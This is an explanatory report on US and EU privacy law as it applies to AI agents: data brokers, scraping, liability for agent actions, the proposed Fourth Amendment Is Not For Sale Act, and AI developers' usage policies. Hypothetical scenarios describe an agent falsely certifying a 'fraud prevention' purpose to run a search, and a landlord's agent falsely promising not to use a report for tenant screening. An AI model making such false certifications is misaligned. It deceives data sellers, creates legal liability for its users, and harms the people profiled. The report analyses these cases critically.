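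Regulators applied these rules to Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs of faces from websites and social networks. Its software turns each face into a set of measurements. A customer uploads a photograph and receives matching pictures with links to their sources. By 2024, the collection held more than 30 billion photographs, according to the Dutch regulator.

| Regulator | Decision against Clearview |
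|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million fine (2022) |
| Greece | €20 million fine (2022) |
| France | €20 million fine (2022), and €5.2 million more for not complying (2023) |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine (2024) |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine (2022); a tribunal overturned it in 2023, but a higher tribunal sent the case back in 2025 |

The French regulator, CNIL, found that posting a photograph online does not make it free for such use. It reasoned that people who post pictures do not expect a company to use them for a facial recognition system that police can search. The British dispute was about whether the law applied to a foreign company that served foreign police, and the higher tribunal decided that it did.

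Clearview has denied that European law applies to it, and has no office in the EU whose assets regulators could seize. The fines are therefore clearer evidence of what the law forbids than of its effectiveness. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

The most effective American action against Clearview relied on an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting faceprints. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under that law by agreeing not to give most private businesses in the country access to its database. It can still sell to federal agencies and to police outside Illinois. In 2025 a federal judge approved a second settlement, which gave the people in the database a claim to a 23% stake in the company.

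European regulators do not fully agree about ordinary scraping. The Dutch authority said in May 2024 that scraping by private organisations and individuals would almost always be illegal. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the authority's view that a purely commercial aim could not be a legitimate interest, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had passed its members' details to sponsors. CNIL's guidance of June 2025 lets AI developers rely on legitimate interest if they take precautions, such as setting precise limits on what they collect and skipping sites that object to scraping.

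That French guidance concerns training data, which a developer collects from millions of pages with little interest in any individual who appears in them. The case for relying on the same legal ground is weaker when an agent collects one woman's posts in order to judge her, because the collection is meant to affect her.

### Records that buyers need a reason to obtain

US law comes closest to the European approach for a few kinds of record. Three statutes limit who can obtain them and why.

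| Records | Statute | Some permitted uses |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and background reports | Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970) | Lending, insurance, hiring, renting out a home |
| Driver and vehicle records held by states | Driver's Privacy Protection Act (1994) | Insurance, litigation, checking details that a customer supplied |
| Customer records from financial institutions | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (1999) | Preventing fraud, carrying out a transaction, obeying legal process |

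The Fair Credit Reporting Act has the most explicit certification rule. A company that sells reports must make customers identify themselves, certify their purposes for wanting the information, and certify that they will not use it for anything else. A customer who obtains a report without a permitted purpose breaks the law. A person who knowingly and wilfully obtains one under false pretences commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

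Congress passed the driver records law after a stalker killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer in 1989. An investigator he hired had obtained her address from California's motor vehicle department. The law lets people sue anyone who knowingly obtains their records for a purpose it does not permit, and a court can award at least $2,500. Companies that resell the records must keep a list of the recipients and their stated purposes for five years.

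The financial privacy law mainly regulates banks and similar companies, but it also limits what recipients of their data can do with it and forbids anyone to trick a bank into revealing a customer's records. Investigative databases often contain data covered by both this law and the driver records law, and typically ask the user to pick a permitted purpose from a menu before searching. An AI agent could easily pick one.

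People-search sites try to avoid the Fair Credit Reporting Act by telling customers not to use their reports to screen tenants or employees. The FTC doesn't consider such a notice enough to avoid the Act. In 2012 it obtained an $800,000 penalty from Spokeo, which had marketed its profiles to employers. In 2023 TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate agreed to pay $5.8 million after the FTC alleged that they had sold reports covered by the Act despite their disclaimers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule in December 2024 that would have brought many more data brokers under the Act, but withdrew it in May 2025.

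### Foreign buyers and location data

Two federal measures restrict sales of personal data based on who the buyer is. One, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, bars data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. A 20% stake held from one of those countries can count as control. The FTC enforces the Act.

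A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 covers more kinds of seller. It forbids sales above set quantities to buyers linked to "countries of concern", a list that also included Cuba and Venezuela when the rule was issued. The limit for precise location data is 1,000 American devices. When an American company sells such data to other foreign buyers, it must make them promise not to resell it to those countries. To comply, a seller must know who its customer is, which is harder when an agent buys through somebody else's account.

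For sales within the United States, the FTC has relied on its general power to stop unfair practices. In January 2024 it announced an order forbidding X-Mode, a location data broker that had become Outlogic, to sell data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches. Its later orders against Gravy Analytics and Venntel contain a similar ban, with exceptions for some national security and law enforcement uses. The orders also require the companies to check that people consented to the collection. A broker not under such an order can still sell the nurse's location history if it complies with other laws.

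### California's deletion platform

Four states regulate data brokers, but only California lets residents ask all its registered brokers to delete their data in a single request, according to Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?*. The Delete Act of 2023 created the system for these requests, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) runs the register and enforces the law.

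The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that brokers must register every January and that more than 600 had done so by August 2026. Since 1 August, they have had to check the platform at least every 45 days and process the requests. The fine for failing to do so is $200 per request per day. *California takes historic action against data brokers* (2026), from Governor Newsom's office, counted more than 475,000 requests by 13 August, so a broker that ignored them all could in theory owe $95 million a day.

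CalPrivacy told its board in August that only about 30% of registered brokers had started on the deletion requests, according to Safar's *California DROP Is Now Enforceable. Are Data Brokers Ready?*. The first 45 days had not yet ended, which makes the low figure less alarming. In September, legislators passed a measure to shorten the cycle to 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

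On 24 November CalPrivacy announced that more than 600,000 Californians had used DROP, with an average of over 200 deletions each. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, points out that the announcement did not explain what counts as a deletion. A person with 200 deletions may have been deleted by fewer than 200 brokers, because an earlier release counted "consumer profiles", and one broker may hold several about the same person. The figures also come from the brokers' own reports, and independent audits do not begin until 2028.

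The agency has brought small but frequent enforcement cases. In August it fined LocateSmarter, an Iowa broker, $30,600 for failing to register and $79,890 for requiring people to give part of their Social Security numbers to opt out of sales. Paul, Weiss notes that LocateSmarter also sold inferences, such as whether someone was "litigious", and that the law counts inferences as personal information. In September CalPrivacy (2026) announced a fine for SalesIntel Research, which offered to "de-anonymize" visitors to its customers' websites. By the same reasoning, a company whose agents identified strangers and sold the results could be a broker.

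Brokers must also disclose in the register whether they shared or sold data in the past year to the federal government, police, certain foreign states or developers of generative AI, as CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) explains. An error costs $200 a day even if it was an honest mistake.

Much of the data available to an agent falls outside DROP. California's definition of personal information excludes government records open to the public and much of what people publish themselves, so deeds and public posts can stay on sale. The Act also exempts data that credit reporting and financial privacy laws already cover. A request does not apply to a buyer who obtained the data earlier and does not resell it. The nurse cannot use the platform because she lives in Georgia.

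### Who is responsible for what an agent signs

Legislators dealt with part of this question before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. A 2000 federal statute also upholds contracts made by electronic agents, provided the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind.

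Under the official comment to the 1999 law, the program is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left courts room to adapt. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's Assistant as a tool fits the drafters' original approach.

A user cannot easily avoid a website's terms by saying he never saw them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company ran a program that queried a database of website owners every day to find sales leads. The database's terms forbade using the data for mass marketing but appeared only after each query. The Second Circuit held the company to the terms because it knew them and kept coming back. A person who has never heard of a site, and whose agent visits it once, has a stronger argument against being bound than Verio had. But if the agent clicks "I agree", a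 court would probably treat the click as the user's.

Treating the program as a tool is stricter on users than treating it as a representative. An employer can sometimes disown a contract that a human representative had no authority to make, if the other side had no reason to think otherwise, but a user cannot disown a contract on the ground that his tool lacked authority. The stricter rule seems fair for terms of service, since the site cannot know what the user told the agent. It seems harsher if the site knows that it is dealing with an agent and hides a costly condition where only software would accept it.

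#### When an agent certifies something false

False certifications are harder to attribute than contracts. Suppose a user types "find out everything about this man", and the agent selects "fraud prevention" from a database's menu because the search will not run otherwise. The criminal part of the credit reporting law requires someone to act knowingly and wilfully. The user did not know about the certification, and the agent is not a person. At the *Amazon* hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The panel did not need to answer, but a court dealing with a false certification might have to.

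Civil liability is easier to establish. A user who obtains a credit report without a permitted purpose can owe damages for negligence, and the Supreme Court has held that reckless violations count as wilful, which allows larger awards. Someone who lets an agent certify purposes without supervision may be reckless, especially if he has seen it do so before. If he reads the agent's log and uses the data anyway, he can no longer claim ignorance.

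#### The company that deploys the agent and the company that built it

A business that puts an agent to work is normally the user for these purposes, and courts have been unreceptive to attempts to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave about fares. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case.

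The developer faces more legal risk if, beyond supplying the model, it runs the servers that visit the websites, holds the broker account through which the agent buys data, or advertises the agent for a purpose that the law restricts. Terms that make the user responsible can help the developer recover money from the user, but they don't bind a stranger whose data the agent obtained.

A New Hampshire case suggests that supplying information about a person can create a duty to that person. In 1999 Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an online investigation service, for Amy Boyer's Social Security number and workplace address. A subcontractor got the address by telephoning Boyer under a false pretext. Youens drove to her workplace and killed her. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), the state's highest court held that someone who sells information about a person must take reasonable care not to expose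 that person to a foreseeable risk, such as stalking. No court appears to have applied this duty to an AI developer. The argument for doing so would be strongest against a company selling a people-finding agent and weakest against one whose general assistant had opened a public web page.

### A landlord's agent looks up an applicant

Suppose the nurse sells her house and applies to rent a flat in Savannah. The landlord tells an AI agent to check whether she would be a good tenant. It buys a $5 report from a people-search site, ticking a box to say it will not use the report for tenant screening. It then finds forum posts by someone who works nights on a children's ward and owns a greyhound, concludes she wrote them, and copies them. The landlord reads in the posts that the writer has been ill and behind on her bills, and rejects the nurse.

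The purchase is the landlord's clearest mistake. Renting out a home is a permitted purpose under the credit reporting law, so he could have bought a proper tenant-screening report by certifying that purpose. Instead, the agent made a false promise to a site that says it does not provide such reports. That breaches the site's terms, and the site could close his account or sue him. Whether he also broke the credit reporting law depends on whether the site's report is legally a "consumer report". The FTC's cases against Spokeo and TruthFinder suggest that the disclaimer would not settle the question, and that the site might also be liable if it had marketed itself to landlords.

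If the report is covered and contributed to the rejection, the landlord must tell the nurse that it did and name the company that supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. The landlord might not realise he has this duty, because the agent promised on his behalf that he would never use the report in this way.

The scraping is safer for him. If the forum is open to everyone, *hiQ* suggests that copying the posts is not hacking, although that ruling does not bind a court in Georgia. If the agent stayed logged out, the forum may have no contract with him. If it created an account to read members' posts, it probably accepted the forum's terms for him, and the forum could sue him if those terms forbid scraping. The nurse could not sue over that contract, because she has no rights under it.

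The applicant may have a claim over how the landlord used the posts. The Fair Housing Act forbids most landlords from rejecting tenants because of disability, religion, race or having children, among other things. An agent that reads everything will tend to collect such facts, and a landlord who has seen that an applicant is ill will find it harder to prove that he ignored it. He may lawfully refuse her for being behind on bills, even if the posts belong to a different nurse.

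The notice rule would not reveal that error, because it covers information from consumer reporting agencies and not the landlord's own research. That could change if the agent came from a company that charged landlords for compiling such profiles. The Act treats a business as a reporting agency if it regularly assembles information about people for that purpose, and in 2011 FTC staff applied that definition to a company that searched social media for employers. The agent's company would then have to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy, and the nurse would be entitled to a notice that named it.

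If the flat were in Lyon, the GDPR would have required the landlord to have a legal ground for both collecting and using the posts. He would have had to tell the nurse where he got them, whether or not he rejected her, and she could have objected that they were not hers. Collecting details about her health would probably have been unlawful, because the GDPR generally forbids it unless the person has clearly chosen to make them public, and it is not obvious that she did so by writing under a false name.

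## What would the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act change?

No federal statute requires an agency to get a court order before it buys the nurse's location history from a broker. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar police and intelligence agencies from making such purchases. Members of Congress have introduced several versions since 2021, and the House passed one in 2024, but none has become law. The bill mainly regulates paying for data, so it would do much less to limit what an agency's AI agent infers from records the agency already holds or can read for free.

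### Which purchases the 2021 bill covered

The *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act* (2021) would bar intelligence agencies and police at every level of government from obtaining certain records from a third party "in exchange for anything of value". It would amend the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which does not currently cover sales by data brokers. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the bill with 19 other senators, three of them Republicans.

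The ban applies to customer records, the contents of messages, and locations calculated from radio signals such as GPS. The data must concern someone in the United States or an American abroad. It must also have come from a phone or internet company, from the person's online account, or from their device. The nurse's location trail qualifies because a broker's code inside her weather app collected it from her phone, and it would still qualify after four resales.

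The bill covers even a record without a name if someone could identify the person by combining the record with other information. As AI agents get better at such matching, the bill's ban would apply to more supposedly anonymous data, even if Congress never amended the text.

People-search sites could keep selling property deeds to the police, because deeds do not come from an account or a device. Airline ticket records are probably outside the ban too. Agencies that do neither police nor intelligence work could still buy location data, but they could not pass it to agencies that do. US Special Operations Command, which reportedly bought the prayer app's data, may be one of these agencies.

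Another part of the bill would narrow the gap for foreign intelligence work by making the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) the only means of getting Americans' location, browsing and search histories inside the United States or from a company there. The same rule would apply to anything the government would need a warrant to demand. Since *Chatrie*, that includes phone location history for any length of time, so the decision widened the effect of a clause senators had written five years earlier.

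Agencies could still force a broker to hand over records by getting the kind of court order they would need for a phone company's records. A broker could also give agencies records for free, because the ban covers only exchanges for value. ODNI's policy treats a free trial of a paid product as a commercial transaction, but the bill does not mention free trials.

### Data obtained by deception or in breach of terms

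The 2021 bill would also ban buying "illegitimately obtained information". This covers records that someone got by deceiving the person they describe or by breaking into a device or account. It also covers records taken from an online service in a way that breaches its agreement with users or conflicts with its privacy policy.

Those last clauses cover some scraped data. Senator Wyden's office said in a 2021 summary that the bill would prevent the government from buying from Clearview AI, because the company had copied its photographs in breach of the websites' terms. The bill's effect could be less certain for a scraper that never logs in, because it may have no agreement with the site to breach, as Judge Chen found when he interpreted Meta's terms in 2024.

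### What the House passed in 2024

The House version kept most of the 2021 text. Before the final vote, members adopted an amendment on exemptions from Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Amendments to H.R. 4639*. The *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*, as passed, exempts:

- posts that someone voluntarily made public on social media
- government records and "widely distributed media"
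- data for background checks to which the person consented in writing
- data from number plate cameras.

The exemption for public posts undoes much of the protection against scraping. "Illegitimately obtained information" must be a "covered record", and a public post no longer is one. A company could therefore scrape open profiles in breach of a site's terms and sell them to the police. The exemption applies to posts by "a covered person", who need not be the person pictured, so a photograph of the nurse posted by a friend would probably be exempt too. The bill as passed would probably not have stopped most sales by Clearview, despite what its sponsor said in 2021.

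The House passed the bill on 17 April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, with one member voting present (ProPublica, *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*). The Senate never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended.

An amendment by Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, had failed five days earlier on a 212–212 tie. It would have required a warrant to search communications collected under Section 702 for information about Americans. The amendment concerned messages the government had already intercepted rather than data it had bought.

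### The 2026 versions

In March 2026, Wyden and Senators Mike Lee, Elizabeth Warren and Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (S. 4082). Title II of this much longer bill keeps the name Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but its text is largely new. A House bill, H.R. 7901, has a matching Title II.

The new Title II would cover any data that someone could reasonably link to a person or a household device, including airline tickets and shopping records, wherever the seller got it. But it would bind only federal law enforcement. A separate section deals with intelligence agencies, and state and local police would only have to publish yearly figures on what they spent, the kinds of data they bought and roughly how many people it covered.

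| | 2021 Senate bill | 2024 House text | 2026 Title II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may not buy | All police; intelligence agencies | The same | Federal law enforcement |
| Data covered | Customer records, messages and phone location | The same, with exemptions | Any data linkable to a person, including derived data |
| Public posts | Covered if the seller got them in breach of terms | Exempt | Exempt if the seller swears to their origin |
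| Number plate cameras | Probably not covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Searching data already held | Not restricted | Not restricted | Restricted |

Under Title II's exception for public data, the seller must state under penalty of perjury that the person voluntarily made the data public and that everyone who handled it obtained it lawfully. If the data has changed hands, each earlier holder must make the same sworn statement. The exception never applies to location or biometric information, according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. The bill does not count a photograph as biometric information, but it does count an identification made by measuring a face, so Title II would restrict Clearview more than the House text did.

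Title II drops the separate ban on data taken in breach of a site's terms. It requires the collector to have complied with "all applicable laws and regulations", a phrase that probably does not cover private contracts.

Federal police could still buy a dataset that covers both Americans and foreigners if they had no reasonable way to remove the Americans' data. They would have to design their searches to exclude Americans and destroy, without reading it, any information about Americans that the searches returned.

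Biggs introduced a rival House bill, H.R. 7816, a week before Wyden's. According to BillTrack50's *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026* (2026), the bill had eight sponsors, all Republicans, and was still in committee. It follows the older model and covers both police and intelligence agencies. In April, Biggs offered similar text as a replacement for another House bill, H.R. 8035 (*Amendment to H.R. 8035*, 2026).

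### What a person could do about an illegal purchase

The 2021 and 2024 texts would bar illegally bought records, and any evidence derived from them, from every trial and official hearing in the country. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act does not currently exclude stored records from evidence when agencies obtain them in violation of its rules. The proposed bar has no exception for officers who acted in good faith and does not expressly limit objections to the person in the records. Under it, the defendants in the Missouri murder case might have been able to challenge the purchase of the babysitter's data.

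The bill creates no new right to sue, but it would be added to a part of the 1986 law that already lets people sue the United States for wilful violations and recover at least $10,000. To sue, the nurse would first have to learn of the purchase, and no version of the bill requires an agency to tell her.

Title II goes further by barring federal agencies from using illegally bought data in investigations, even as a source of leads. Under that rule, the customs agents who tipped off the police in San Luis would have broken the law even if nobody had mentioned phone tracking in court. S. 4082 would also help people who cannot prove that an agency holds their data. Under section 310, anyone with a reasonable basis to believe that a federal official is violating their rights would count as injured for the purposes of a lawsuit. The Supreme Court might not accept this, since it held in *TransUnion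 v. Ramirez* (2021) that Congress cannot turn something harmless into an injury by statute.

### How the bill would apply to AI agents

None of these texts mentions AI agents, so the result depends on definitions that legislators wrote for analysts and databases.

Every version of the bill covers an agency that licenses a broker's search tool, even if the agency's AI agent only sends questions to the broker's servers and gets back answers while the dataset stays with the broker. To "obtain in exchange for anything of value" includes receiving information as part of a paid service, and the bills specifically list access fees and licensing fees. The agency would have a weak argument that an answer such as "yes, this phone was at all three meetings" is not a record, because the older texts cover a "record or other information". The argument would be weaker still under Title II, which names derived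 data.

**A contractor's agent scrapes public posts.** The 2021 bill would cover the sale if the agent had breached the site's terms, but the House text would exempt it. Under Title II, the contractor could sell the nurse's own forum posts if it swore that she had made them public. That exception would not cover posts that other people wrote about her. An agent that copied a whole forum would collect both kinds, and an employee would have to swear to the origin of thousands of unread posts.

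Title II might not cover open web pages. Its definition of personal data leaves out anything lawfully available through "widely distributed media", a phrase it does not define. Federal financial privacy rules use the same phrase and give an unrestricted website as an example. A judge would probably read the phrase more narrowly here, because otherwise the detailed exception for public posts would be mostly redundant.

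If the agency's staff ran the agent on its own computers, there would be no seller, and no version of the Act would apply. The answer is less clear if the agency pays an AI company whose servers visit the site and return the posts. Title II might treat the company as the seller, because the agency would be receiving personal data as part of a paid service.

**A model infers location from lawful data.** An AI agent might work out the nurse's town from her posts about the half marathon and her hospital. The House text would not cover this, because its definition of location information is limited to radio signals. Title II does not define "location information". If a court accepted that the term includes an inferred town, Title II would bar a company from selling the agency that conclusion. But the agency could still have its own model draw the same conclusion from posts it had collected itself,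 in which case the bill would protect the nurse very little.

The 2021 and 2024 texts would ban agencies from obtaining data but would not apply to data they bought before the law took effect. An agency could still run new AI agents on its old files, but it could not pay to renew access to a broker's live service.

Title II restricts searching as well as buying. Federal officers could not search personal data for "particular" people in the United States, or Americans abroad, unless the person consents, the agency has a court order that would let it demand the data, or the person's safety is threatened. Read literally, this would stop an FBI agent from looking up a suspect in the bureau's own case files, so a judge would probably confine it to bought data. It is unclear whether it would then cover data bought before the law. Title II would also bar federal police from searching data that another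 agency bought in a way the ban would forbid, and this rule has no cut-off date.

The word "particular" leaves a gap for agents. An analyst who asks for the organisers of the protests is not looking for any particular person, but the answer names the nurse. The Section 702 provisions of the 2026 bills handle this better. S. 4082 would require a warrant to read the results of a search if a significant purpose was to retrieve information about people in the United States, whether or not anyone typed a name. Biggs's amendment covers "any technique, whether manual or automated", to detect information about Americans. It also applies the warrant rule to mixed datasets that include Section 702 material, unless the agency can limit the search to the other data. An agency that put its bought records into the same system as its intercepts could therefore need a warrant to search those records.

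### Objections from police and intelligence officials

The Biden administration opposed the House bill. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2024) called its exceptions "narrow, unworkable" and listed work that depends on commercial data, including protecting American personnel, tracking fentanyl shipments, detecting cyber threats and helping victims of child exploitation. It also argued that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same data, which would eliminate any privacy benefit.

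After the House passed the bill, ten police, sheriff and prosecutor groups argued in NAPO's *Law Enforcement Statement on House Passage* (2024) that it would take lawful and readily available tools from investigators and delay their response to threats of mass violence. Congressman Murphy's office gave similar reasons for his vote against it.

The sponsors' main reply is that government access is different. Reason's *Biden Opposes Bill* reports that Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat who cosponsored the House bill, said he disliked anyone having the data but that warrantless government access should trouble everybody. A marketing company cannot arrest the nurse, so keeping her location from the police has some value even if the company still has it. The argument about foreign buyers is also weaker now. A week after the House vote, President Biden signed the law against brokers' sales to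 foreign adversaries, and the Justice Department's rule followed in 2025. Private buyers in the United States remain largely unrestricted, and the Act would not change that.

The objection about lost leads is more serious. Investigators could still get a court order for a broker's records, but a warrant requires probable cause, and agencies often buy data before they have it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) answers, in a model bill for state legislatures, that police have enforced criminal law for more than 230 years without evading warrants. That is true, but criminals in earlier centuries did not have phones or encrypted messages. A better reply is that geofence warrants, where courts allow them, already let police look for an unknown suspect near a crime scene. Agencies have not published figures on how many cases began with bought data, so neither side can show how much the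 ban would hinder investigations.

### Section 702 and the fight over renewal

Bills about Section 702 keep including the purchase ban partly because supporters see warrantless purchases and warrantless Section 702 searches as the same problem. The government can read an American's messages without a warrant if it collected them while targeting a foreigner, and it can get her location without a warrant by buying the data. Closing only one route would make the other more attractive. Section 702 also expires unless Congress renews it, which gives reformers leverage. S. 4082 would extend it to April 2030 in return for the new limits.

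Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. A special court approves the programme's scope each year, and the law allows collection until the current approval expires. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the Brennan Center calculates that it will expire on 17 March 2027. The lapse did not affect data purchases, which never depended on Section 702.

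Three senior officials, including the Attorney General and the head of the CIA, wrote to Congress in November asking it to restore the law and warning that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. The government has said that more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Officials can also point to a fall in the FBI's searches for Americans, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The 2025 figure was about a third higher than the 2024 figure, an increase ODNI called slight.

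Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, planned to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterm elections, and the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued for renewal before then because "it's going to be a very different 702" if Congress waits until next year. Mark Warner, his Senate counterpart, also wants a renewal before January (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them.

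On 12 November EFF and more than 25 other groups urged Congress to keep the renewal of Section 702 out of the defence bill, require a warrant for searches about Americans, and close the "data broker loophole", critics' name for the government buying personal data without a warrant. In early December, House and Senate negotiators had still not decided whether to include the renewal. If they add a simple extension, supporters of banning these purchases will lose their best chance to attach the ban to a bill Congress feels it must pass.

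### State laws

In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases. Senate Bill 282 bars state and local agencies from buying sensitive electronic data, including precise location, unless they have a warrant, an investigative subpoena or the person's consent. It does not bind federal agents in Montana, such as those from the FBI or ICE. The 2026 federal Title II would complement it, but would leave the Missouri highway patrol free to buy phone location histories.

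In May 2024, the ACLU adapted Wyden's 2021 bill into a model that other states can copy, the *State 4th Amendment Is Not For Sale Act* (2024). Rhode Island legislators introduced a version in February 2026, and it went to the state's House Judiciary Committee (Rhode Island General Assembly, *The 4th Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*, 2026).

### Proposals that regulate use instead

Two other federal bills from 2026 would regulate searches or the use of data, whether or not the government paid for the data. *H. R. 8470* (2026), introduced by Kentucky Republican Thomas Massie, would require a warrant for every search that "significantly" intrudes on a person's privacy or security and let people sue over violations. The warrant requirement could cover an agent's report on the nurse even if every source was free. But judges would have to decide what counts as a search and which intrusions are significant,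 and they already disagree about both under the mosaic theory.

The *Fourth Amendment Restoration and Protection Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from July, would bar the government from using information acquired under FISA in any investigation or court case. It would not apply to data that agencies buy without relying on FISA.

The European Union already limits some kinds of inference by law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet, and using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling. The bans apply whether or not anyone paid for the data. However, the Act exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not stop an intelligence service from running an agent like the one that found the nurse.

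## What do AI developers now forbid their models to do with personal data?

The usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict monitoring people without their consent, but none expressly forbids buying personal data from a broker. Governments can negotiate separate terms. In February 2026 one such negotiation collapsed, partly over whether the US military could use Anthropic's models to surveil Americans, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

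Developers write several kinds of rules. A usage policy binds customers, who can lose their accounts if they break it. Documents such as Claude's constitution guide a model's training and so affect which requests it refuses. A contract binds one customer, often a government, and can replace parts of the usage policy.

### Usage policies

Anthropic announced new rules for its Claude models on 8 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, and some of the new examples draw on surveillance misuse that the company saw over the past year. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November, forbids customers to track a person without consent by monitoring their location, movements, online activities, communications or associations. The ban includes "analysis of previously collected data", so it covers searching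 an old location file as well as live tracking. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade article, gives the example of a company that goes back through its logs or chat histories to follow individuals.

Anthropic's rules on profiles are narrower. Customers may not unmask people who post under false names, or compile dossiers on anyone, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". Another rule bans combining data from several sources into profiles for sale without the person's agreement, but only if this furthers another use the policy prohibits. A people-search company that used Claude to merge property deeds with old directories might therefore comply.

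OpenAI's latest *Usage policies* (2026), published on 21 October and in effect from 20 November, forbid attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. Unlike Anthropic's ban on dossiers, this ban applies whatever the customer's purpose. But it covers only private or sensitive information, and OpenAI does not define those words. It is unclear whether a deed and some public posts become private once an agent has combined them. Judges face much the same problem under the mosaic theory.

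OpenAI also bars customers from classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, inferring sensitive attributes, or predicting crimes solely from profiling. Several of these bans closely resemble those in the EU's AI Act, but OpenAI applies them to customers everywhere.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent and using personal data without "legally-required consent". The second rule adds little in the United States, where the law seldom requires consent. Google may make exceptions when a use's substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

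| Developer | Tracking people | Compiling profiles | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Needs consent, even for stored data | No dossiers meant to harass, surveil or harm; limits on sale | No use for tracking people |
| OpenAI | Needs authorisation if the information is private or sensitive | Same rule as for tracking | No databases without consent; no real-time identification in public places |
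| Google | Needs consent | No specific rule | Needs consent where the law requires it |

Meta and xAI rely more on existing law. Meta's policy for Llama 4, a family of downloadable models released in 2025, forbids collecting or inferring private or sensitive information about people unless the user has a legal right to do so. Meta cannot see what people do with a downloaded model, and they have no account for it to close. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is now called SpaceXSI. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 12 October, bind consumers to a separate acceptable use policy. In an earlier version of that policy, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), the company promised users as much control as was compatible with lawful, responsible and safe use. xAI's earlier terms for businesses, also titled *Terms of Service*, barred customers from violating other people's rights, including their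 right to privacy. The nurse in Georgia has few such rights in facts that she or a county office has published.

### Scraping, buying and acting on the results

Anthropic comes closest to a rule on scraping, forbidding customers to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Read literally, this covers an agent that opens an account on a forum and copies posts against the forum's terms. The nurse could not enforce those terms herself, but Anthropic could suspend the customer. OpenAI forbids breaching other people's systems but does not mention their terms, and courts have generally not treated copying pages open to the public as hacking.

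If an agent lawfully buys a report from a people-search site, the purchase itself breaks none of these rules, but the tracking and profiling rules may still limit what the customer does with the report.

All three companies also restrict decisions about housing. OpenAI and Google require human review or supervision of automated decisions. When a customer uses Claude to approve, deny or rank rental applications, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the recommendation and also requires the customer to tell the applicant that AI was involved. The landlord in Savannah would therefore have to tell the nurse about the AI even if he had relied only on forum posts, which the credit reporting law's notice rule does not cover. He could avoid this duty if the agent only collected the posts and he made the judgement himself, because Anthropic exempts research and summaries that don't include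 a recommendation.

Anthropic makes customers responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other tools. Cornelißen concludes that a customer cannot excuse a breach by saying the agent acted on its own. Anthropic's help page *Using agents according to our Usage Policy* (2026) also bars customers from using agents to build profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics or "personal circumstances". The ban would probably cover a profile built around the nurse's illness and debts.

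Anthropic says it monitors use of its products and may warn, limit or suspend customers who break the rules. The people whose data is used have no role in this enforcement. Problems may also be harder to notice when a customer's purpose is lawful. In the experiment by Ko and colleagues, agents linked two records of the same person while answering ordinary business questions. A policy that forbids identifying people "in order to" harm them does not apply to a link that nobody intended.

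### What the models learn to refuse

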